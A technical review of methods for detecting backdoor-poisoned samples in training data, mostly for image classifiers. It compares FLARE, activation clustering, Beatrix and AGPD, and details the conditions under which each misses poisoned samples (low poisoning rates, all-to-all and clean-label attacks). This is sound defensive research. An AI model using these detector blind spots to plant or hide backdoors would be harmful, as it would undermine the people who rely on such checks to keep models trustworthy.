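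Across all six attacks, Jebreel and colleagues' detector found an average of 98.1% of poisoned inputs on CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate of 1.3%, and nearly all of them on traffic signs, with a false positive rate of 5.9%. When the researchers replaced cosine similarity, which compares direction, with ordinary distance in a test on IAD, the share found fell from 99% to 53%.

Someone cleaning a training set can't simply copy the method, because it needs verified clean samples to compute the centroids. Jebreel and colleagues used a tenth of the test set, or 1,000 images for CIFAR-10. Unlike new inputs, the samples the defender wants to check were also used to train the network. It may have memorised some of them, so the gap between layers could look different.

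### Attacks for which no single layer works

All of these results come from attacks with one target class. Hou and colleagues also studied all-to-all and untargeted attacks, and plotted activations from early, middle and late layers for 2,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a tenth of them poisoned. Images poisoned with the all-to-all form of BadNets were separate from the clean ones in layers such as the sixth and tenth but mixed with them in later layers. Those poisoned with the all-to-all form of WaNet showed no clear separation in most layers.

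Hou and colleagues attribute this to how hard these backdoors are to learn. With a single target class, the trigger alone determines the answer. In an all-to-all attack, the network also has to recognise what the image shows, since a triggered car and a triggered bird need different answers. In an untargeted attack, the trigger doesn't predict any particular label. The researchers tracked attack success over the first ten passes through the training data. It rose quickly to nearly 100% for attacks with one target class, but for the others it stayed below the accuracy on clean images, and for untargeted attacks it was close to zero.

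The FLARE paper concludes that a detector for all types of attack should use every hidden layer. Its method needs no verified samples and examines the whole dataset at once instead of one class at a time.

### How FLARE builds its features

FLARE begins with a classifier trained on the suspect data. Each hidden layer slides a set of small filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The scale of these values varies a lot between channels, so FLARE first makes them comparable.

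FLARE uses batch normalisation, a component of many image networks that keeps a running mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each channel during training. It treats a channel's values as if they came from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and replaces each activation $a$ with its probability density. The further a value is from the mean, the lower its density.

The normal density is

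$$\hat{a} = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}, \qquad z = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma}$$

The paper's formula seems to contain a misprint, because its exponent has $a-\mu$ where the normal density has $(a-\mu)^2$.

Hou and colleagues write that unusually large and unusually small activations both get low values, and that all values lie between 0 and 1. With a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the two versions give:

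| Activation | As printed | With the square |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.089 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| −3 | 1.788 | 0.004 |

Only the version with the square treats both extremes as unusual. It can still exceed 1 when a channel's standard deviation is below about 0.4, so the claim about the range isn't exact either. This doesn't affect the next step, which uses only the lowest value in each channel.

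FLARE keeps that lowest value and discards the rest of the channel. The idea is that a trigger causes an extreme response somewhere in the image, and the minimum captures it wherever it is. If $\hat{a}_{c,i,j}^{(l)}$ is the density at position $(i,j)$ in channel $c$ of layer $l$, the feature is

$$r_c^{(l)} = \min_{i,j} \hat{a}_{c,i,j}^{(l)}$$

FLARE then joins the features of all channels in all hidden layers into one long vector for each training image.

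### How FLARE finds the poisoned cluster

The vectors are too long to cluster efficiently, so FLARE shortens them with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbours together while mapping points into fewer dimensions. It then applies HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions. HDBSCAN starts with all the points in one cluster and gradually reduces the distance allowed between neighbours. This splits the cluster repeatedly, producing a tree of clusters.

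The density level $\lambda$ is 1 divided by the distance allowed between neighbours. If a cluster $C$ first appears at level $\lambda_s^C$ and breaks up at level $\lambda_e^C$, its stability is

$$\kappa^C = \lambda_e^C - \lambda_s^C$$

For example, a cluster that appears when the allowed distance is 2 and lasts until the distance falls to 0.5 has a stability of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If it breaks up at a distance of 1, its stability is 1. HDBSCAN normally sums a score over all of a cluster's members, which favours large clusters. Hou and colleagues changed the definition because clean samples greatly outnumber poisoned ones.

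The whole dataset should now split into a clean cluster and a poisoned one, but the late layers get in the way. They pull the classes apart, so the clean images form one cluster for each class. FLARE deals with this by dropping layers from the end:

1. Build the vectors from all hidden layers, reduce them and cluster them.
2. Starting from the top of the tree, follow the larger branch for up to three splits. If the stability of any cluster on the way exceeds a threshold of 0.02, keep the current set of layers.
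3. Otherwise, drop the last remaining layer and start again.
4. Once the layers are settled, split the dataset into two clusters at the top of the tree and flag the more stable one as poisoned.

The last step assumes that poisoned images form the tighter cluster because they share a trigger, whereas clean images vary more. FLARE therefore needs the clean images to form a cluster too, but a less stable one than the poisoned images form. If the clean cluster is more stable, FLARE flags the clean images.

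### What FLARE detects

Hou and colleagues tested FLARE against 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, with 10% of the dataset poisoned. FLARE's results differed most from those of activation clustering, which uses the last hidden layer. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images found, followed by the false positive rate.

| Attack | Form | Activation clustering | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | all-to-one | 99.5% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
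| BadNets | all-to-all | 0.04% / 10.0% | 100% / 0% |
| BadNets | untargeted | 0.7% / 9.9% | 100% / 0% |
| WaNet | all-to-one | 90.4% / 0% | 98.1% / 0% |
| WaNet | all-to-all | 0% / 10.0% | 95.8% / 0% |
| WaNet | untargeted | 0.3% / 9.9% | 80.5% / 0.1% |

Four other defences, which rely on the network's predictions instead of its hidden layers, also failed on the all-to-all and untargeted attacks, where none found more than 35% of the poisoned images. FLARE's weakest result was on untargeted WaNet, where it missed about 970 of 5,000 poisoned images. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged only 0.01% of the images.

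The all-to-all form of the attack can't fully explain why activation clustering failed in the all-to-all BadNets test, because Chen and colleagues had used the same form on handwritten digits and found nearly all of the poison in the last hidden layer. In the BadNets test, the method flagged about 4,500 clean images and two poisoned ones. Each class contained about 4,500 clean images, and a network retrained on the remaining data was about ten percentage points less accurate, roughly what it would lose by never learning one of ten classes. The method may have split one class correctly but discarded the clean part and kept the poison. If so, the last layer did separate the two groups in that class, and the mistake was in choosing which group to flag.

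### How much each part of FLARE contributes

Hou and colleagues changed parts of FLARE to see which ones mattered. In one test, they kept a single minimum for each layer instead of one for each channel. The share of poisoned samples detected fell from 100% to 89.6% for the all-to-all BadNets attack, and from nearly 100% to 88.3% for an attack that uses a different invisible trigger in each image. One minimum per layer was therefore enough to detect almost nine-tenths of the poisoned samples, but the individual channels hold extra information.

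Dropping the late layers had more effect on clean images. FLARE wrongly flagged 20.15% of them without this step, compared with 0% when it could drop layers. Hou and colleagues added the step for attacks like WaNet, in which the attacker also plants triggered images with correct labels, making the poisoned and clean groups harder to tell apart.

The stability threshold has a safe range, but not a wide one. Hou and colleagues tried five values on five attacks:

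| Threshold | Highest false positive rate among the five attacks |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01% |
| 0.02 (default) | 0.01% |
| 0.03 | 0.01% |
| 0.04 | 33.89% |
| 0.05 | 40.67% |

FLARE found nearly all of the poison at every setting, so the only harm came from wrongly flagging clean data. A higher threshold makes FLARE drop more layers. At 0.04, false positives occurred with a clean-label attack, and at 0.05 they also occurred with all-to-all BadNets. A defender with a new dataset would see only that FLARE had flagged a large part of it. This apparently happened in a later test by Han and colleagues, where FLARE discarded so much clean data that accuracy fell to around 50%.

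### Results at lower poisoning rates

A poisoning rate of 10% of the whole dataset is high. Hou and colleagues also tested FLARE on five attacks at lower rates, down to 2%, and report that it still found nearly all of the poison with almost no false positives. Yang and colleagues got much worse results on twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, all with a single target class and with 1% to 5% of the dataset poisoned. On average, FLARE found 41.3% of the poison and wrongly flagged 10.3% of the clean images.

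That average combines five attacks in which FLARE found at least 88% of the poison with seven in which it found no more than 7%, including BadNets at 1% (7% found) and WaNet at 5% (1.4% found). One would expect this from a method that flags a whole cluster, since it misses almost all the poison when it picks the wrong one.

The lower poisoning rate doesn't fully account for the difference. Both groups tested FLARE on the attack that gives each image its own invisible trigger, using ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Hou and colleagues report near-perfect detection at every poisoning rate from 2% to 10%, but at 5% Yang and colleagues found that FLARE caught only 0.9% of the poisoned images and flagged half of the clean ones. The cause may be a difference in how they trained the network or set up the attack. If so, FLARE is sensitive enough to these details that relying on it without a check is risky.

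Yang and colleagues' own detector used a single late block of ResNet-18 and found at least 98.2% of the poison in each of the same twelve attacks, including the seven on which FLARE failed. It had the advantage of a verified set, but the result still shows that one late layer can contain enough information to detect an attack with a single target class. The result may not extend to all-to-all attacks, which Yang and colleagues didn't test. Their detector first looks for a class that stands out from the others, and no class should stand out if an attacker poisons them all equally.

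## Turning activations into a feature vector

After picking a layer, a defender has to turn its output into a list of numbers that a detector can compare across samples. In an image network, this output is a three-dimensional block of channels × height × width. The layer that Tamang recorded has 128 channels of 8 × 8 activations, or 8,192 numbers per image.

### Flattening, averaging and taking the maximum

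Flattening lists every number in the block in a fixed order. Averaging keeps only each channel's mean, and taking the maximum keeps only each channel's largest value. For Tamang's layer, either averaging or taking the maximum would shorten the vector from 8,192 numbers to 128. The table shows all three methods for a single channel of 2 × 2 activations.

| Image | Flattened | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
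| Clean, weak response | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Clean, moderate response everywhere | (3, 3, 3, 3) | 3 | 3 |
| Trigger in the bottom right corner | (1, 2, 1, 8) | 3 | 8 |
| Trigger in the top left corner | (8, 2, 1, 1) | 3 | 8 |

The average is the same for both triggered images and the second clean one, but the maximum separates the triggered images from that clean one. Flattening also separates them, but it treats the same trigger in different corners as unrelated. The two triggered images' flattened vectors are 9.9 apart, while the first clean image's vector is 8.0 from one and 7.1 from the other. A detector that looks for a tight group of poisoned samples would do badly on flattened vectors if the trigger's position varied between images.

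Averaging dilutes a small trigger more as the grid gets larger. If a trigger adds 8 to one activation in the corner, the average of a 2 × 2 channel rises by 2, but the average of an 8 × 8 channel rises by only 0.125. The averages for ordinary images may well differ by more than that. Averaging works better for a trigger that covers the whole image, such as a faint overlay. If the overlay adds 0.5 at all 64 positions, the average also rises by 0.5, and much of the random variation between positions cancels out.

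Averaging can hide only so much near the end of a network, because many image networks already average each channel just before the classifier. *Dynamic Backdoors with Global Average Pooling* (2022) points out that this discards much of the information about position, so a trigger could work anywhere in the image. Tamang's network averages right after the recorded layer, and its classifier receives only the 128 averages. A trigger that changes the network's answer must therefore change some of those averages. This argument doesn't apply to earlier layers, because the filters after them can still respond to a single corner.

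Taking the maximum misses a trigger that lowers activations. FLARE avoids this by looking for extreme values in both directions. Yang and colleagues flatten the block of activations, keeping every value. They record the block before the network's final pooling step in all four of their architectures.

### Grouping samples by label

Most detectors then group the vectors by label and examine each class separately. In late layers the largest differences are between classes, so an algorithm that splits the whole dataset in two might separate animals from vehicles. Grouping by label removes those differences, and poisoned samples make up a larger share of the target class than of the whole dataset.

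Chen and colleagues describe grouping samples by label, but their printed algorithm groups them by the class the network predicts. The two groupings are almost the same for training data once the network has learned to give poisoned samples the attacker's label.

Some samples don't have a single label, such as images for segmentation, where every pixel has its own class. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) groups these images by the class that covers the most pixels, and reports that Beatrix, a detector described below, was ineffective with this grouping. The cause could be the grouping or Beatrix's features, since a trigger may affect only the pixels of a car in an image that is mostly road.

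Grouping also lets a defender compare classes, and Yang and colleagues' detector relies heavily on this comparison. When they skipped it and checked the samples in every class, the detector found about as many poisoned samples, but its average false positive rate rose from at most 2% to between 47% and 63%.

This comparison doesn't help if an attacker poisons every class. Grouping also splits up the samples that share a trigger, so no single group shows how many there are. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10 in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*. SCAn, which compares classes, found at least 87% of the poisoned samples in nine of ten attacks with one target class. It found none in two all-to-all attacks and five attacks with five target classes each.

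Activation clustering examines each class on its own, and its results were almost the reverse. It found no poison in any of the ten attacks with one target class, but an average of 86.9% of it in the attacks with five. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the high poisoning rate caused the failures. The method relies on poison being the minority in a class, but poison made up half of the target class when there was only one, compared with about a sixth of each when there were five. In the two all-to-all attacks, activation clustering found 29% and 50% of the poison, so grouping by label doesn't always hide an attack on every class, but detection is still unreliable.

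### Reducing the number of dimensions

Flattened vectors are awkward to process. For one class of CIFAR-10, Tamang's vectors form a table of about 5,000 rows and 8,192 columns. The standard routine for finding the table's main directions ran out of memory, so Tamang had to use another.

A more basic problem is that distances become uninformative in high dimensions. Suppose each feature varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a trigger shifts just one feature by 10. With $d$ features, the typical distance between two clean samples is $\sqrt{2d}$, and between a clean and a poisoned sample it is $\sqrt{2d + 100}$.

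| Number of features | Clean to clean | Clean to poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 8,192 | 128.0 | 128.4 |

With 8,192 features, the distance between two clean samples varies by about 1 from pair to pair, which is more than the difference the trigger makes. Real activations are correlated, which usually makes the problem milder. Chen and colleagues still considered it serious enough to reduce the number of dimensions before clustering. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) does the same with networks that write code.

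Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which the samples vary most. If $a_i$ is the activation vector of sample $i$ and $\bar{a}$ is the average for its class, the first direction is

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \sum_i \left( v \cdot (a_i - \bar{a}) \right)^2$$

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. The defender keeps the first few directions and describes each sample by its position along them.

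PCA keeps the trigger's signal only if the trigger adds enough variance. If the trigger shifts the activations of a share $\varepsilon$ of a class by a distance $\Delta$, the variance in that direction rises by $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. With a shift of 10, the increase is 9 if 10% of the class is poisoned, but only about 1 if 1% is. Backgrounds, colours and viewing angles also produce variance, and if they take up all the directions the defender keeps, PCA discards the trigger's signal.

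Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. Mixing independent quantities tends to produce a distribution closer to a bell curve, so ICA algorithms typically search for the directions whose values least resemble a bell curve. When a trigger appears in a small share of samples, the direction it affects fits this description, because most values along it lie close together and a few lie far away.

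Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than PCA. They got roughly equal results with 6, 10 and 14 components, but the poison in their data was easy to separate. Common ICA algorithms begin with PCA, rescale the components to equal variance (whitening) and then rotate them. Rotation doesn't change the distances between samples, so if Chen and colleagues used one of these algorithms, ICA's advantage with their clustering method could only have come from the rescaling.

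PCA can also be good enough. Tamang used it to reduce each class's activations to ten dimensions, and clustering then found 91.6% of the poisoned samples when 1% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and 96.0% when 5% was. At 10%, the method flagged nothing. But half of the target class was poisoned at that rate, and the method ignored any cluster that made up more than 35% of its class, so this failure doesn't show that PCA had discarded the trigger's signal.

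Some detectors don't need a separate reduction step. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, both described in the survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), find the main directions as part of their scoring. Yang and colleagues keep the full flattened vector and remove ordinary variation by subtracting from each sample the mixture of verified clean samples that most resembles it. This method found an average of 99.8% of the poisoned samples on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 44.4% when they subtracted the class average instead.

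### Gram matrices

Two images can have the same average and maximum in every channel and still differ in which channels respond together. Beatrix, a detector that Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, records this with a Gram matrix. Each of the $n$ channels becomes one row of a matrix $v$, with a column for each position in the image, and

$$G = v v^\top, \qquad G_{ij} = \sum_k v_{ik} v_{jk}$$

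To get $G_{ij}$, one multiplies channels $i$ and $j$ position by position and adds up the results. Suppose channel 1 is (2, 0, 2, 0) in two images. Channel 2 is also (2, 0, 2, 0) in the clean image, but (0, 2, 0, 2) in the poisoned one. Both channels have an average of 1 and a maximum of 2 in both images, but the Gram matrices differ:

$$G_{\text{clean}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 8 \\ 8 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{poisoned}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 0 \\ 0 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

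The flattened vectors would differ too, but they would also change if the same pattern moved to another part of the image. The Gram matrix sums over all positions, so moving the pattern wouldn't change it.

Ma and colleagues make a similar argument about groups of samples. If $x$ is an activation vector with mean $\mu$ and covariance $S$, then

$$E[x x^\top] = \mu\mu^\top + S$$

Clean and poisoned samples can therefore have different Gram matrices on average even if their mean activations are identical, as long as their covariances differ. This matters for attacks that give each image its own trigger, where Ma and colleagues found the means less useful for telling the two groups apart.

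Beatrix also computes higher-order versions, which raise every activation to a power $p$ first:

$$G^{p} = \left( v^{p} (v^{p})^\top \right)^{1/p}$$

Higher-order Gram matrices give more weight to large activations. The channels (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both give 4 on the diagonal of the ordinary Gram matrix, but at order 4 they give 1.4 and 4. Ma and colleagues tried up to nine orders. The false positive rate levelled off at four orders, which they used for most of their tests.

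The feature vector is large. $G$ is symmetric, so nearly half of its entries are duplicates and can be dropped, but with $n$ channels and $P$ orders that still leaves $n(n+1)P/2$ numbers. For a layer with 128 channels and four orders, the vector has 33,024 entries, about four times as many as Tamang's flattened vector.

Beatrix examines each entry separately because Ma and colleagues used 30 verified clean images per class, too few to estimate how so many entries vary together. For each entry, it computes the clean samples' median and their median absolute deviation, which is their typical distance from that median. An entry counts as abnormal only if it lies more than ten of these deviations from the median. A sample's score is the average amount by which its entries exceed this limit, as a fraction of the limit.

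One CIFAR-10 test gave a trained network new inputs, half of them poisoned with IAD's per-image triggers. Beatrix found 99.0% of the poisoned inputs, while SCAn found 28.6%. 95.4% of the inputs Beatrix flagged were poisoned.

Yuan and colleagues got a very different result when they tested Beatrix on training samples. With the same attack, dataset and architecture, it found 0.4% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the clean ones. They gave it ten clean images per class instead of 30, but this may not explain the whole gap, since Ma and colleagues could identify the poisoned class with only eight. Whatever the cause, the original result is weak evidence that Beatrix can clean a training set.

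### Gradient directions

Yuan and colleagues' detector, AGPD, uses gradients instead of activations. The gradient measures how much a slight increase in each activation would change the score for a sample's label. Gradients can separate samples whose activations are similar.

Suppose a network computes its "speed limit" score as 2 × ReLU(*a*₁ − 1) + 3 × ReLU(*a*₂ − 1). A real speed-limit sign has activations (1.2, 0.9), and a stop sign with a sticker has (0.9, 1.2). These vectors are only 16° apart. For the real sign, only the first term is nonzero, so the score's gradient with respect to the activations is (2, 0). For the stickered sign, only the second term is nonzero, so the gradient is (0, 3), which is 90° from the first.

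The choice of layer matters here too. If a linear classifier follows the last hidden layer, the gradient at that layer is just the classifier's weights for the class. It is the same for every sample with that label and can't help. AGPD uses convolutional layers, where the gradient also depends on which later units are active. It averages the gradient over all positions to get one number per channel:

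$$g(x, y) = \frac{1}{HW} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{w=1}^{W} \frac{\partial f_y(x)}{\partial a_{:,h,w}}$$

Here $f_y(x)$ is the score for label $y$, $H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the grid, and $a_{:,h,w}$ holds the activations of all channels at one position.

AGPD has three stages:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data. For every sample and layer, measure the angle between the sample's gradient and that of a verified clean sample with the same label.
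2. Look for classes whose gradients are unusually spread out.
3. Remove the samples in those classes whose gradients point away from the clean sample's.

For the second stage, let $c_i$ be the cosine of the angle between sample $i$ and the clean sample. Let $d_i$ be the cosine of its angle with whichever sample in the class is furthest from the clean one. The spread of a class with $n$ samples is

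$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i - d_i)^2}$$

If all the gradients in a class point roughly the same way, both cosines are near 1 and the spread is near 0. If they form two groups at 90° to each other, as in the speed-limit example, one cosine is 1 and the other is 0 for every sample, so the spread is 1. AGPD picks the layer where one class stands out most. It flags a class whose spread is at least about 11 median absolute deviations from the median for all classes. In an all-to-all attack, there may be no class that stands out, in which case AGPD flags every class with a spread above 0.3.

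The third stage gives each sample in a flagged class a score:

$$s_i = \frac{1 - d_i}{(1 - d_i) + (1 - c_i)}$$

The score is 0 for the furthest sample and 1 for a sample whose gradient points the same way as the clean sample's. AGPD removes every sample that scores below 0.05, finds the new furthest sample and repeats this until the class is empty. It then goes back to the point where the distribution of scores was changing least between rounds and discards only the samples it had removed by that point. It chooses this point because the scores should change while it is removing poisoned samples, settle once they are gone, and change again when it starts removing clean ones.

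Yuan and colleagues tested AGPD with 10% of the dataset poisoned, or 5% for clean-label attacks. Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, it found an average of 96.7% of the poisoned samples, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. It found more than 97% in each of the two all-to-all attacks in that set. AGPD used ten clean samples per class for these results, but with one per class it still found over 90% of the poisoned samples in many of the attacks.

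Gradients separated the samples better than activations did in all eight attacks tested, as measured by the silhouette score. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two groups are further apart and more compact. The gain from using gradients was large for BadNets (0.66 against 0.53) but negligible for IAD (0.47 against 0.46).

The standard version of AGPD found none of the poisoned samples in a faint clean-label attack that worked 88% of the time. It found almost all of them when it used the 200 furthest samples instead of the single furthest one.

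Yang and colleagues later tested both Beatrix and AGPD at lower poisoning rates, mostly 1% to 5% of the dataset and sometimes less. Each cell shows the average share of poisoned samples found, followed by the false positive rate.

| Test | Beatrix | AGPD |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 23.9% / 8.6% | 96.7% / 0.2% |
| Yuan and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 27.2% / 9.9% | 99.9% / 0.1% |
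| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 81.2% / 3.9% | 71.2% / 4.1% |
| Yang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 37.4% / 3.7% | 43.3% / 0.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, Tiny ImageNet | 53.7% / 10.6% | 63.9% / 15.8% |

Each detector did best in tests by people who weren't trying to beat it, but AGPD's results on CIFAR-10 are better than its average suggests. In seven of the eight attacks that changed labels, it found at least 95% of the poisoned samples with almost no false positives, and in the eighth it found 71%. Its average is low because it found no poisoned samples in three of the four clean-label attacks.

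On the two datasets with more classes, AGPD found almost none of the poisoned samples in eight of 18 tests and at least 83% of them in the other ten. This pattern suggests that the second stage often failed to pick the right class. In four of the Tiny ImageNet tests where AGPD found most of the poisoned samples, it also flagged about a third of the clean images.

### Comparing the features

The evidence for each feature comes from a detector that uses it, so a failure may be due to the detector rather than the feature. The times below are for CIFAR-10 and exclude training the network. Yuan and colleagues measured all of them except FLARE's, which its developers measured themselves.

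| Feature | What it captures | Cost | Poison found | Poison missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened activations minus a mixture of clean samples | Every activation and its position, with ordinary variation removed | 30 clean samples per class | At least 98% in all 30 tests with one target class | None so far, but no all-to-all tests |
| Channel averages | Overall strength of each channel | Very low | No separate test; should suit triggers that cover the image | No separate test; may miss small triggers in early layers |
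| Channel extremes (FLARE) | The most unusual response in each channel | 3 minutes | All-to-all and untargeted BadNets | Seven of twelve CIFAR-10 attacks at 1–5% of the dataset |
| About ten components per class (activation clustering) | Main differences within a class | 1 minute | Simple triggers on digits; most attacks with five target classes | Attacks that poison half of one class |
| Gram matrices (Beatrix) | Which channels respond together | 9 minutes; clean samples | IAD, in new inputs | IAD, in training samples; many attacks on CIFAR-100 |
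| Gradient directions (AGPD) | Which activations the label's score depends on | 5 minutes; at least one clean sample per class | Most attacks on CIFAR-10 that change labels, including all-to-all | Three of four clean-label attacks in one CIFAR-10 test; eight of 18 attacks on datasets with more classes |

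## Clustering the activations of each class

If some of the images labelled "speed limit" are really stop signs with a sticker, the activations for that label should form two groups. Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks for such groups inside one class at a time. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses it, alongside another detector, and treats a sample as suspect if either one flags it.

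### The procedure

The defender:

1. trains a network on the whole suspect dataset;
2. runs every training sample through it and records the last hidden layer;
3. groups the activation vectors by label;
4. reduces each vector to ten numbers with independent component analysis;
5. splits each class into two clusters with k-means;
6. decides which of the clusters, if any, are poison.

Chen and colleagues clustered each class's activations with k-means. They also tried three other algorithms, but k-means gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. On traffic signs, k-means separated poisoned from clean images without error when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned.

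The last step is the difficult one. K-means with two centres always returns two clusters, so it also splits a class that contains no poison. It can even split a poisoned class in the wrong place, because it knows nothing about triggers and only tries to make the clusters compact:

$$\min_{C_1, C_2} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert a_i - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the reduced activation vector of sample $i$, and $\mu_k$ is the centre of cluster $C_k$.

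Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of a class of $n$ samples is poisoned, and the trigger shifts those samples by a distance $\Delta$. Separating them from the clean ones lowers the sum by $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$. K-means could instead cut the class in half along its widest direction. If the samples follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in that direction, and the trigger acts at right angles to it, the cut lowers the sum by $2n\sigma^2/\pi$. K-means therefore prefers to separate the poison only if

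$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} > \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

| Poisoned share of the class | Shift needed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 33% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 5% | 3.7 |
| 2.5% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 8.0 |

Rescaling the components before clustering changes these figures, but rare poison still needs a larger shift.

Experiments also show that activation clustering gets worse as the poisoned share of the target class falls. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, put a small patch on handwritten digits and measured an AUROC of 0.997 when 19% of the class was poisoned, 0.757 at 10% and 0.563 at 2.5%. Chen and colleagues had found nearly all of the poisoned samples at 10%, but they poisoned each class with images of only one other digit. Guo and colleagues used images of all the other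 digits, which may have made the poisoned group less compact.

### Three tests for a poisoned cluster

Chen and colleagues proposed three ways to decide whether a cluster is poison, and tried them on poisoned and clean versions of ten classes.

The relative size test flags a cluster that makes up less than a certain share of its class, on the assumption that an attacker can poison at most that share. When 15% of the images labelled "0" were poisoned, k-means split the class 85/15. Without poisoned images, it split the class 47/53.

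The silhouette test measures how well two clusters fit the class. For each sample, let $d_{\text{own}}$ be its average distance to the rest of its cluster and $d_{\text{other}}$ its average distance to the other cluster. The sample's silhouette score is

$$s = \frac{d_{\text{other}} - d_{\text{own}}}{\max(d_{\text{own}}, d_{\text{other}})}$$

and the score of the class is the average over its samples. A high score suggests that the class really does contain two groups, in which case the defender flags the smaller one. For the digit 0, the score was 0.21 with poison and 0.08 without.

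The third test, exclusionary reclassification, trains a new network without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's members. A network trained without the sticker should classify a stickered stop sign as a stop sign. If the network assigns $l$ members their own label and $p$ members the most common other class, the cluster's score is $l/p$. Chen and colleagues suggest flagging the cluster if the score is below 1. When they removed the poisoned cluster from the digit 0, the new network classified 90% of it as the source class, 9, and 1% as 0, for a score of 0.01. A cluster from the clean version scored 15.18.

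The table gives results for six of the ten classes, with the poisoned version first in each cell.

| Class | Share in smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 15% / 47% | 0.21 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 15.18 |
| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Speed-limit signs | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
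| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

### How reliable the tests are

The size test is weak because its cut-off is hard to set. The smaller cluster held 29% of the poisoned warning signs and 30% of the clean 4s, so a cut-off that flags only the warning signs would have to fall between those two figures.

Tamang's cut-off of 35% worked well on the chest X-rays, where 28% of the target class was poisoned. In each of five runs, the test flagged at least 466 of the 471 poisoned images and no clean ones. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, however, it flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. Tamang couldn't explain these false alarms. Both counts are consistent with the test flagging the smaller cluster of a single 5,000-image class, which would be 34.6% of the class in the first case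 and 30.0% in the second, both below the cut-off.

A stricter cut-off avoids false alarms but misses heavy poisoning. Guo and colleagues set their cut-off using clean data. With 36% of the class poisoned, the two clusters matched the poisoned and clean images almost perfectly, but the method flagged nothing because the poisoned cluster was too large. With 55% poisoned, k-means still separated the two groups, but the AUROC fell to 0.001 because the clean group was now the smaller one.

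The silhouette test requires only that the poisoned share be less than half. It missed the poison in the warning-sign class, which scored 0.09 with or without poison, even though k-means had separated the poison perfectly. The class includes varied signs, such as pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights, and the poison came from both stop signs and speed-limit signs. Two loose clusters can get a low silhouette score even when the boundary between them is correct.

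Chen and colleagues suggest a silhouette threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, or one based on trusted clean data if the defender has any. Later work suggests that no fixed threshold will suit every network. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the thresholds that detected the most attacks on CIFAR-10 without false alarms, and found 0.52 for a wide network and 0.29 for a narrower one. They could do this only because they knew which datasets they had poisoned, and even then the test missed some attacks.

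Reclassification gave the right answer for all ten classes, and Chen and colleagues recommend it. Some of the published percentages don't quite match the scores, but the discrepancies are far too small to change any verdict. For the poisoned film reviews, 5% kept their label and 95% went to the source class, which gives a score of 0.05, not the printed 0.01.

The disadvantage is the training time. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, calls the test impractical when there are many classes. At the speed of Hou and colleagues' training run on CIFAR-10, testing one cluster from each of ten classes separately would take almost four hours, and 200 classes would take more than three days. The test would probably also miss clean-label attacks, because the new network would still classify a poisoned image of a bird as "bird", which matches its label.

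### Mixed classes and film reviews

A class can contain natural subgroups, and k-means might split it along those instead of separating poisoned samples from clean ones. Poisoned samples from several source classes might also end up in different clusters. Chen and colleagues looked for these problems in five experiments, including the one with merged digits.

| Source of the poison | Target class | Accuracy | F1 score |
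|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7, 8 and 9 merged | 99.93% | 99.78% |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 7, 8 and 9 merged | 99.9% | 99.68% |
| 7, 8 and 9 merged | 0 | 99.98% | 99.95% |
| 7, 8 and 9 as separate classes | 0 | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Stop and speed-limit signs | Warning signs | 100% | 100% |

Neither problem occurred. These are simple images with a conspicuous trigger, though, and results on photographs are less consistent.

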